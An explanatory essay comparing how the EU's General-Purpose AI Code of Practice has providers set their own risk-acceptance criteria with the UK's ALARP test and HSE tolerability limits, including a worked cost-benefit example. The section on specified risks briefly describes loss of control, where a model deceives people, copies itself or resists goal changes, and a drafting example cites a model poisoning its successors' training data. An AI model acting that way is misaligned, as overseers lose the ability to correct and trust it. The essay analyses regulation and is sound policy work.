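# Acceptable risk in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, compared with the UK's ALARP test

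## What the EU Code and the ALARP test are

Some useful technologies can do harm on a very large scale, and engineers can remove much of the danger but never all of it. Before a reactor starts up, a gas platform begins production or a company releases a powerful AI model, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Union and the United Kingdom use quite different tests for this decision, the EU for advanced AI models and the UK for hazardous industrial sites.

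The EU test is in the Safety and Security chapter (the Code, for short) of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. A company that signs the Code writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them with a safety margin, and goes ahead with a model only if its risk meets them. The UK test is decades older. The operator of a nuclear site or an offshore oil and gas installation must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which roughly means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Regulators publish limits on risk and judge for themselves whether the operator has done enough.

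### Article 55 and the models it covers

The Code exists because of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and which partly covers general-purpose AI models. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Act defines these models by their generality, meaning that they can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Every provider, meaning a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, must keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

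Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers whose models carry "systemic risk". They must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", as the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes it. They must also report serious incidents and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 sets no figure or test for how much risk may remain after mitigation, a gap the Code fills for the companies that sign it.

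Systemic risk has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. A model that helps a small group make a pathogen could meet this definition, but a chatbot that gives one user bad legal advice falls well outside it.

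Capabilities are hard to compare in advance, so the legislators also chose a proxy, the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic operations. A processor performing a thousand trillion of these per second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, which is why developers train on many thousands of processors at once.

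The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code were uneasy about this number. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, they say they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 providers. Estimates already suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, many of them no longer at the frontier. The experts urged the Commission to use its existing powers to update the threshold, let providers contest the presumption quickly, or look at capabilities directly. Having each provider write and defend its own risk criteria presumably suits a dozen well-staffed laboratories better than it would suit a few hundred firms.

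### A voluntary Code under a binding law

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a model with systemic risk must comply with Article 55. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers, but following the Code creates no such presumption. The drafters wrote in the Code's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

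CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that on 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code of Practice meets the requirements of Article 55 and of Article 53, which sets out the documentation and copyright duties. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could in principle still find that a company that followed the Code had broken the law.

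The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines.

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Kroet (2025) had reported about 26 companies in the first batch, though the Commission cautions that some names may not appear on its list immediately. If the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 covered providers is right, at least six of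 the 21 have no model that Article 55 covers, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them yet.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). According to TechInformed, xAI criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach". For Article 55, xAI is in the same position as the full signatories, but it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

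Meta refused to sign any of the three chapters. According to Kroet, it objected that they restrict innovation. It was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. The law still applies to Meta. If one of its models carries systemic risk, Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as the signatories and has to find its own way to show that it meets them. TechInformed noted that no company based in China was on the first list of signatories.

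### The four specified risks

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the procedure in the Code as a cycle. The provider identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses how likely and how severe they are, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Every signatory's list of risks includes the same four, whatever the model.

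One risk is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to design or acquire. Another is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The drafters were especially concerned with long exchanges in which the person cannot reasonably detect the influence.

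Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. The Code gives a long list of examples, including major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power.

These hazards are unusual by the standards of industrial safety because, in most of the CBRN, cyber and manipulation scenarios, the model works as designed and a person somewhere else uses it to do harm. A reactor or a gas platform can injure people through its own failure, at a known place, and engineers can draw a boundary around the plant.

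### Framework, Model Report and safety case

The Framework is a signatory's standing document on systemic risk across all its models. In it, the signatory describes how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk, and sets out and justifies its acceptance criteria, the tests for whether a risk is acceptable. These usually take the form of risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability that stand for levels of risk. The signatory also lists the safeguards it would need at each tier, estimates when a model will exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explains whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to proceed. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the Framework internally. It reviews the Framework at least once a year after a model reaches the market, and sooner if there are reasonable grounds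 to think the document no longer fits the risks.

The Model Report applies the Framework to one model, or occasionally to several closely related ones. Its core is a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The signatory must also include evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a description of the safeguards and their limitations, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can give a signatory acting in good faith up to 15 more business days, if the signatory sends an interim report with the justification without delay. The signatory does not need the AI Office's approval before release. *The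 EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. A Model Report contains a good deal of raw material for such checks, but the provider has chosen and run most of the tests.

A safety case is the nearest UK equivalent of a Model Report. It is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough to operate in a particular way and place. The duty holder, which is the operator or employer legally required to reduce risk, writes it. A safety case typically describes the plant, identifies the major accidents that could happen there, and shows what prevents each one and what would limit the damage if prevention failed. To demonstrate that the remaining risk is ALARP, the duty holder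 must also explain which further measures it considered and why it rejected some of them. Specialists at the regulator read the argument and can refuse to accept it.

### The two UK regimes

Both UK regimes build on the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators treat that phrase and ALARP as the same test.

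Anyone installing or operating a civil nuclear reactor on land needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a public body independent of the industry. ONR attaches a standard set of conditions to each licence, one of which requires the licensee to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. This duty lasts for the life of the site, from construction to decommissioning.

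The offshore regime is a response to the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed a North Sea production platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators be required to submit a safety case for every installation, and ministers put this into regulations in 1992. Under the current regulations, from 2015, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general safety regulator, assesses safety cases jointly with the government's offshore environmental regulator, and an operator may not run an installation without an accepted safety case.

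### Acceptable, tolerable, and as low as reasonably practicable

UK safety regulation distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones, though people often use the words interchangeably. HSE made the distinction in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), which it wrote after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. In HSE's sense, people tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly. They do not regard the risk as negligible, and they expect the operator to keep it under review and reduce it further where possible. The regulator will not normally allow an activity whose risk is above a published tolerability limit, whatever its benefits.

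ALARP describes how the present risk compares with what the duty holder could still do to reduce it, rather than a particular level of risk. Suppose workers on two platforms face the same annual chance of death. On the first, the operator could halve that chance with a valve that costs a few thousand pounds. On the second, every remaining option would mean rebuilding the platform for a very small reduction in risk. Only the second platform's risk is ALARP. A risk can also be ALARP without being tolerable. An old plant may have no practicable improvements left and still be above the limit of tolerable risk, in which case the regulator would normally expect it to stop operating.

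"Acceptable" is the hardest of these words to define because its meaning differs between the two systems. HSE reserves "broadly acceptable" for risks so small that most people would ignore them in daily life, and for which a regulator will not usually press for more precautions. Under the Code, a signatory may call even a serious risk acceptable if it meets the company's acceptance criteria with the safety margin applied. The Code's glossary defines "systemic risk acceptance criteria" as the criteria signatories use to decide whether systemic risks are acceptable, but it does not define "acceptable", so the word's meaning has to come from each company's Framework.

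## How the Code has providers write and justify their own criteria

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, Commitment 4 sets out how a signatory moves from assessing risk to making a decision. It is about a page long and has two measures. Under Measure 4.1, the signatory writes its acceptance criteria, justifies them and applies them to a model. Under Measure 4.2, it acts on the result. It then gives the AI Office its reasons in the part of the Model Report governed by Measure 7.2.

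### Tiers and their justification

For each systemic risk it has identified, the signatory defines measurable tiers of capability. The tier definitions may also include other factors, such as the model's behavioural tendencies or an estimate of the risk itself. The signatory must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

Suppose a company writes three tiers for cyber offence. A model belongs in the first if it can find known weaknesses in small programs, in the second if it can break into a typical company network with an expert's help, and in the third if it can do so without one. The company's new model passes the tests for the second tier and fails those for the third. These tiers meet the formal requirements, but the company must also describe how it will use them to decide what is acceptable. It might release a second-tier model only to vetted users whose activity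 it monitors, and not release a third-tier model.

There must always be a tier above the one the model under assessment has reached, but nothing in Measure 4.1 requires the company to stop when a model reaches that higher tier. The company could instead write that a third-tier model is acceptable with stronger safeguards. Once it had built such a model, it would have to add a fourth tier so that one remained unreached.

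Signatories must use tiers for the four specified risks. They may use a different kind of criterion for any other risk that tiers do not suit. Damage to democratic debate, for example, has no obvious capability test.

The justification is harder to write than the tiers. A signatory must explain how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. In the example, the company would need evidence that its tests would catch a model able to break in alone, and that vetting and monitoring stop most misuse at the second tier. It would also have to argue that the remaining risk is small enough, and then make the same argument for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control together. The Code contains no method for adding these risks up, and four risks that are each barely acceptable could produce a total that many people would not accept.

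The argument also depends on some level at which a risk is small enough, and the drafters did not set one. If a risk were acceptable because it met the company's own criteria, any company could justify its criteria by citing them, and the requirement to justify them would rule nothing out. So "acceptable" presumably refers to a standard outside the Framework. The closest the Code comes to such a standard is its objective of "a high level of protection of health, safety, and fundamental rights" and a recital in which signatories agree to read every measure in the light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Both are too general to help a company decide whether, say, a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a major AI-assisted attack is acceptable. The AI Office could make the standard more specific by issuing guidance, which signatories agree to read together with the Code.

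The signatory then applies the criteria to the model with a safety margin, to allow for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail.

### The decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They should therefore neither release a model that fails this test nor continue developing it. If the risks are unacceptable, or a signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment.

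The Code does not limit how many times a provider can add safeguards and reassess the risk. This is sensible if the new safeguards work, since a dangerous model with good protection may be safer than a less capable one with none. It also gives a team under commercial pressure repeated chances to meet criteria that its own company wrote.

Under Measure 7.2, the signatory also describes in its Model Report how it reached the decision and lists the conditions under which its justification would fail. Suppose the company above argued that its model was safe because only vetted users could reach it. That justification would fail if thieves copied the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The company would then have to repeat the full assessment, make a new acceptance decision, and update its Model Report within a reasonable time.

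A company must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, even if it drew up only a short list of conditions. Samwald and colleagues give examples of such grounds, including a near miss with a similar model, new tools that extend what the model can do, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the company plans to change the model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish the reassessment before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

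### The shortcut for similarly safe models

Many new models are modest variations on older ones, and repeating every test on each would be expensive and reveal little. Appendix 2 of the Code therefore lets a signatory treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, judging each systemic risk separately. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that add no material risk. The signatory must also not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur, or know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

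The company must still decide whether a qualifying model's risks are acceptable, but it does not have to hire independent evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

The reference model must normally have passed the full assessment itself, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. But a model marketed before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without an acceptance determination, provided that the company understands the model well enough and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models then on the EU market in their statement on the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Under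 this exception, each of the three could serve as a reference for its own developer.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives the drafters' reasoning in a recital, which says that less thorough measures might be enough for models resembling ones that have "already been deployed safely, without significant systemic risks materialising". Months of public use are good evidence about everyday harms, but much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, which might not happen for years even if the risk were unacceptably high.

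The exception should matter less over time. A new flagship model will normally outscore anything from mid-2025, so its developer cannot use such an old model as a reference. The exception is therefore likely to help mostly with smaller and cheaper models. If a reference model later loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Appendix 2 does not itself require the developer to take the newer model off the market in the meantime.

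### From Seoul to the final text

AI companies had agreed to set their own limits before the Code existed. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an agreement with governments that was voluntary and that no regulator was responsible for checking. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to take input on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate.

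The Code's drafters took up the idea in three drafts, published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The first gave little detail on risk acceptance. According to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), it invited comments on which cybersecurity standards should go with different "tiers of severity". The drafters later acknowledged that the first draft's requirements for Frameworks had been spread across the text. They had also asked that a Model Report match the documents a company used internally for its decision. Respondents warned that lawyers might then insist on approving research into systemic risk before staff could begin it. The drafters dropped that request and instead asked for the reasoning behind the decision, an early form of Measure 7.2.

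The second draft came closest to setting a common limit. For every identified risk, a company had to define a tier at which the risk "would be considered unacceptable", at least without safeguards. Where possible, it had to place its tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". It was also to follow any AI Office guidance on where the unacceptable level lay. Had this survived, the AI Office could have compared how much risk companies tolerated in their Frameworks. The drafters also encouraged companies to consider a model's potential benefits when explaining a decision to deploy it, but the final Measure 7.2 omits this suggestion.

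The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped the common scale. The drafters explained in a note that it "contradicted the flexibility afforded to Signatories" to define tiers in different ways. They also made tiers optional for risks outside a selected list. Companies still had to name an "unacceptable systemic risk tier" for each selected risk, and the drafters gave two examples. One was a model that could fully automate cyberattacks at the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. The other was a model that sabotaged its successors by poisoning their training data.

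Outside input was promised at Seoul. The European Commission's third draft required a company to disclose whether governments or others would inform its decisions, but noted that this did "not require input (or authorisation) from external actors". The final text keeps the duty to disclose.

In July the drafters loosened the rules on what the criteria must contain. They replaced the compulsory "unacceptable" tier with one "that has not been reached by the model", which describes the model's abilities without specifying what would be too dangerous. They also removed an instruction in the measure on criteria to align the criteria with internationally endorsed best practice or AI Office guidance.

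The final text also tightened the rules on how a signatory uses its criteria. In the third draft, a signatory compared its results with the criteria "to inform the decision of whether or not to proceed", and its Framework had to describe when it would stop. Under the final text, it can proceed only if the risks meet its criteria. The required justification is also more demanding. Signatories previously had to explain how they chose their tiers and how each tier related to a harmful outcome, but now they have to show that using the tiers ensures acceptable risk.

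The final text also drops a clause on further risk reduction, which bears on the comparison with UK law. The third draft committed signatories to reduce systemic risks to acceptable levels "and further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". The corresponding commitment in the final text is to implement safeguards to ensure that the risks are acceptable.

### Why the drafters left the criteria to companies

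The drafters never set out their full case for letting providers write their own criteria in one place, but most of it can be pieced together from their recitals and notes. They start from the state of the science, describing the search for the most effective ways to make these models safe as "an evolving challenge". An official limit written in 2025 would have had to name a capability and a way to test for it, and either could have been out of date within a year. A company could then claim to be safe because it had passed a test that no longer measured the danger. A company that writes its own criteria can revise them as soon as its researchers learn something new.

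The law also limited what the chairs could do. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the AI Act as product-safety legislation that relies heavily on technical standards. Under EU law of this kind, manufacturers commonly assess their own products first and answer to the authorities afterwards. The chairs mention "challenging legal constraints" without listing them, but one was presumably that a voluntary code could not easily set a numerical limit on risk when legislators had left one out of the Act.

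There is a good argument for self-written criteria even if one distrusts the companies. A firm that writes its criteria early does not yet know whether its next model will pass. By release time it has test results, a launch date and perhaps a competitor's announcement to consider, and having criteria already lodged with the AI Office makes it harder to rationalise a convenient answer. How well this works depends on timing. A signatory must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and in any case at least two weeks before release. It may also update the Framework later, as long as it records how and why. The record of a late change might embarrass the company but would not prevent it from making the change.

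A written justification also gives critics something specific to challenge. Under the Code, a company has to justify where it sets its limit, whereas with an official limit it would only need to show that it was below it. The AI Office can also ask why one company accepts a capability at which another stops. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* welcomed the measure on acceptance criteria for making release decisions more transparent, although the company, which hosts AI models for other developers, thought that the draft weakened transparency overall. Outsiders will usually have less information than the AI Office, because signatories publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

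### Two objections

Civil-society critics object that companies assess their own work. The open letter on self-declarations described earlier raises this objection to the most demanding duties in general. It applies especially to acceptance criteria, because a company that stands to earn billions from a model decides how dangerous the model may be, chooses the tests and announces that it has passed.

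The Code includes some independent checks. Signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release. If they cannot find any after an early search, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Within the company, the Code's example arrangement gives the job of monitoring systemic risk to an executive with no responsibility for research or products. These measures help prevent a company from fooling itself about test results. They offer less protection against poorly chosen criteria, because the evaluators measure what the model can do and need not judge whether the company has set the right limit on risk. The third draft had called for "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", a broader phrase that might have covered that judgement.

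Companies also have some say over which risks need criteria. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the selected risks included neither discrimination nor harm to privacy. Large-scale illegal discrimination had been on the second draft's list, so every signatory would have had to define an unacceptable level of it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that the change made such risks "optional" and contradicted the Act. The final text partly addresses these objections by requiring signatories to consider discrimination and privacy when they list possible risks, and to set acceptance criteria for any that they identify as systemic. But a company that concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination does not have to set criteria for it.

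*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described some provisions as "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements". It warned that they would use up limited risk-management resources without clearly improving safety.

The complaint that acceptance criteria create too much work is not very persuasive. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged that large companies should manage the systemic-risk provisions without much trouble, with one exception. That draft included the common scale, which the drafters later abandoned. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the provisions would cover only about 25 models. Companies can also start from a sample Framework based on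 the Code, which METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, has put into the public domain.

It is less clear whether the drafters went beyond the Act. Article 55 already obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it is hard to know when mitigation is finished without some criterion for how much risk may remain. Measure 4.1 can therefore be read as a way of carrying out that duty. The promise in Measure 4.2 is harder to find in the Act, because Article 55 does not expressly forbid releasing a model that fails the provider's own test. A provider that objects can decline to sign and show compliance in another way, as Meta has chosen to do. However, Meta was one of the 16 companies that accepted a version of the Measure 4.2 promise at Seoul.

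## How UK law tests whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the law rather than the employer sets the test for whether a risk is low enough. The Court of Appeal set out the main test in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The judges had to decide what made a precaution "reasonably practicable".

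HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's new staff, quotes the Court of Appeal's definition of "reasonably practicable" from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The term is narrower than "physically possible". The mine's owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave the risk as it is only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

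The *Edwards* test is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the employer must take a measure even if it costs more than its benefits are worth, unless the excess is gross. HSE tells its staff that spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. According to HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the regulator's main account of how it makes decisions, an employer's ability to pay makes no difference to what it must do.

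The criminal courts apply the same test under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Prosecutors must normally prove every part of an offence, but under section 40 of the Act the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The employer knows its plant and costs much better than a prosecutor does. A company that never considered an obvious precaution will struggle to prove this, because it has no record of weighing the cost against the risk.

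### Three regions and four limits

The *Edwards* test has no upper limit on risk, so a plant can pass it and still be too dangerous to run. HSE dealt with this problem in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), the revised edition of its 1988 document. Under this approach, a regulator asks whether a risk is so great that nobody should be allowed to run it, or so small that it needs no further precautions. If it is neither, the regulator asks whether the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

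In 2001, HSE extended this framework to the other industries it regulates. It divides risks into three regions:

- **Unacceptable.** The activity has to stop unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue.
- **Tolerable if ALARP.** The activity may go ahead if the operator has assessed the risk properly, reduced it until it is ALARP, and reviews it from time to time.
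- **Broadly acceptable.** The legal duty still applies, even though HSE does not usually press for more precautions.

The evidence an operator needs depends on which region the risk falls in. For chemical sites in the middle region, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* asks for a site-specific demonstration, with more detail where the risk is higher. In the lowest region, the operator may rely on codes and standards if they are up to date and relevant. The operator must also spend more as the risk rises. Just below the limit of tolerability, HSE expects considerable effort even for a marginal improvement.

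HSE designed the framework to combine three ways of regulating, each of which it thought inadequate alone. A fixed ceiling on risk gives everyone the same minimum protection, but can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids waste, but puts no limit on the risk one person may have to bear. Requiring state-of-the-art technology everywhere ignores cost; in HSE's example, a furniture factory would have to be as clean as a medicine factory. The framework sets a ceiling, relies mainly on weighing costs against benefits below it, and uses technical standards to support both.

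HSE has put numbers on the boundaries only for risks of death:

| Boundary | HSE's figure |
|---|---|
| Limit of tolerable risk for a worker | 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year |
| Limit of tolerable risk for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year |
| Upper edge of the broadly acceptable region, for both | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death a year |
| Limit for an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 chance a year |

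The limit for workers is high enough that someone exposed to it for 40 years would have roughly a 4% chance of dying from the job. The public limit is ten times stricter and applies to people on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". The lowest threshold, one in a million, is far below the ordinary risk of dying from any cause, which HSE puts at about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime.

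The figure for large accidents came from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE studied the installations, Parliament discussed the results, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE later used that judgement as a benchmark for other major sites. It warns that the figure may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

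HSE says that the limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 worker in 13,000 died in agriculture, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying (including offshore oil and gas), and 1 in 21,400 in construction. These averages can hide a small group at much greater risk, but all are less than a tenth of the limit. HSE explains that it derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control. Public concern also often makes a risk unacceptable before it reaches the limit.

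Employers still have a duty to reduce risk when exposure is below a limit. For hazards such as radiation and asbestos, the 1992 document describes setting a limit at a level of exposure that is only just tolerable, then requiring each employer to do better where reasonably practicable. HSE (2025) likewise does not regard its current control limit for asbestos as a threshold below which the cancer risk is acceptable.

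### Relevant good practice

HSE tells its staff that they can decide "the great majority of cases" by comparing an employer's precautions with relevant good practice, so most ALARP decisions involve no calculation of risk. Good practice means the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when an employer applies them properly to the case. Many of these standards are in regulations, government guidance, and codes of practice approved by HSE's governing body. HSE also considers standards from technical bodies and trade associations, and it consults employers, unions and safety professionals about what should count as good practice. An employer may depart from good practice only if it can show that its own measures control the risk at least as well.

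This spares the owner of a small workshop from estimating the annual chance that an unguarded blade will injure someone, because the trade already knows that the blade needs a guard. HSE's working assumption is that the people who agreed the standard struck the right balance between cost and risk at the time. If every workshop weighed cost against risk for itself, many would get it wrong, and some would argue that their machine runs too rarely to justify buying a guard. HSE expects a guard however briefly the machine is used.

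Good practice is the standard HSE recognises, which may be lower than the best practice in the industry. If a few companies adopt stricter precautions, their competitors do not have to follow until HSE has evaluated and recognised the new standard. A company that set itself a stricter standard may return to the recognised one. The recognised standard can go out of date, so HSE reviews whether new knowledge or technology justifies a higher one.

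A new technology may have no relevant good practice. The employer should then follow existing standards as far as they apply and consider what further measures it could take. The presumption is that it will take them. Professional judgement is often enough to decide whether a further measure is worth its cost. Where nobody can say how likely an accident is, HSE assumes that it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. Advanced AI would probably need this approach, since developers and regulators have had little time to agree on which safeguards work.

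Formal cost-benefit analysis is for cases that remain unclear, mostly in high-hazard industries. An employer cannot use it to justify an intolerable risk or to argue against good practice, and it is not enough on its own to make an ALARP case.

### A worked example

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses the example of an imaginary chemical plant that has 25 years left to run. An explosion there would kill 20 people and injure 340, some of them permanently. Analysts put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE calculates how much the owner could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk.

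For each kind of harm, HSE multiplies the number of people by the value of preventing one such case, the annual chance of the explosion and the number of years:

| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
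| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

The explosion would cause about £37 million of harm, but the total is small because the chance of it happening in the plant's remaining life is only about 1 in 4,000.

The owner can refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, which here is worth £9,283. HSE therefore multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, which it considers unlikely to be above 10. With a factor of 10, the owner might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000, and it would have to justify using a lower factor.

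The choice of factor is a matter of judgement. HSE notes in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it and that HSE has no formula for it. HSE's nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb from a public inquiry in the 1980s, with a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In the example, a factor of 2 would give a ceiling of about £18,600, a fifth of HSE's figure.

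The tolerability limits would not require the owner to spend anything. Even a worker who was certain to die if the explosion happened would face a risk of only 1 in 100,000 a year, one-hundredth of the limit for workers. The owner has to consider spending £93,000 because the risk is still above the broadly acceptable level and there may be a practicable way to remove it.

HSE offers the calculation only as a coarse screen for options. The values date from 2003, and the method leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to money in the future. HSE allows employers to discount future safety benefits by no more than 1.5% a year, which would reduce the £9,283 to about £7,700, but they must discount future costs by at least 3.5%. The rates differ because HSE expects people to value safety more as they become richer. The method is still in use, and UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis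 to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from an association of pipeline operators, has new examples and an updated value for preventing a death.

HSE's rules also let the owner count the cost of installation, training, maintenance and production lost while fitting the equipment, but not the cost of a luxury version. Oil that stays in the ground during work on a platform does not count as lost production, because the operator can still sell it later. The owner must subtract any savings. If the explosion would wreck a £100 million plant, preventing it saves an expected £25,000, so a safety system priced at £110,000 would count as costing £85,000.

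### The case for the test

Supporters like ALARP because it does not need rewriting whenever technology changes. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), guidance on applying the test in the nuclear industry, calls this kind of regulation "technology neutral and enduring", unlike detailed rules that need regular amendment. HSE argued in 1992 that its approach compels employers "to be always on the look-out to do better" without requiring them to do anything impracticable.

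Suppose a system that would remove the explosion risk at the imaginary plant costs £200,000. The owner can reasonably refuse to buy it. If the price falls to £50,000, the owner probably has to buy it, although neither the law nor the plant has changed. A fixed limit would not require this of a plant already below it.

The result of the test also depends on the site. If the same plant were due to close in a year, removing the risk would be worth only about £370, and the owner would not have to spend more than about £3,700. That seems a sensible use of money, though it means people near an old plant may have less protection than people near a new one. HSE accepts that upgrading older plant to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, but still expects partial upgrades where they are worth the cost.

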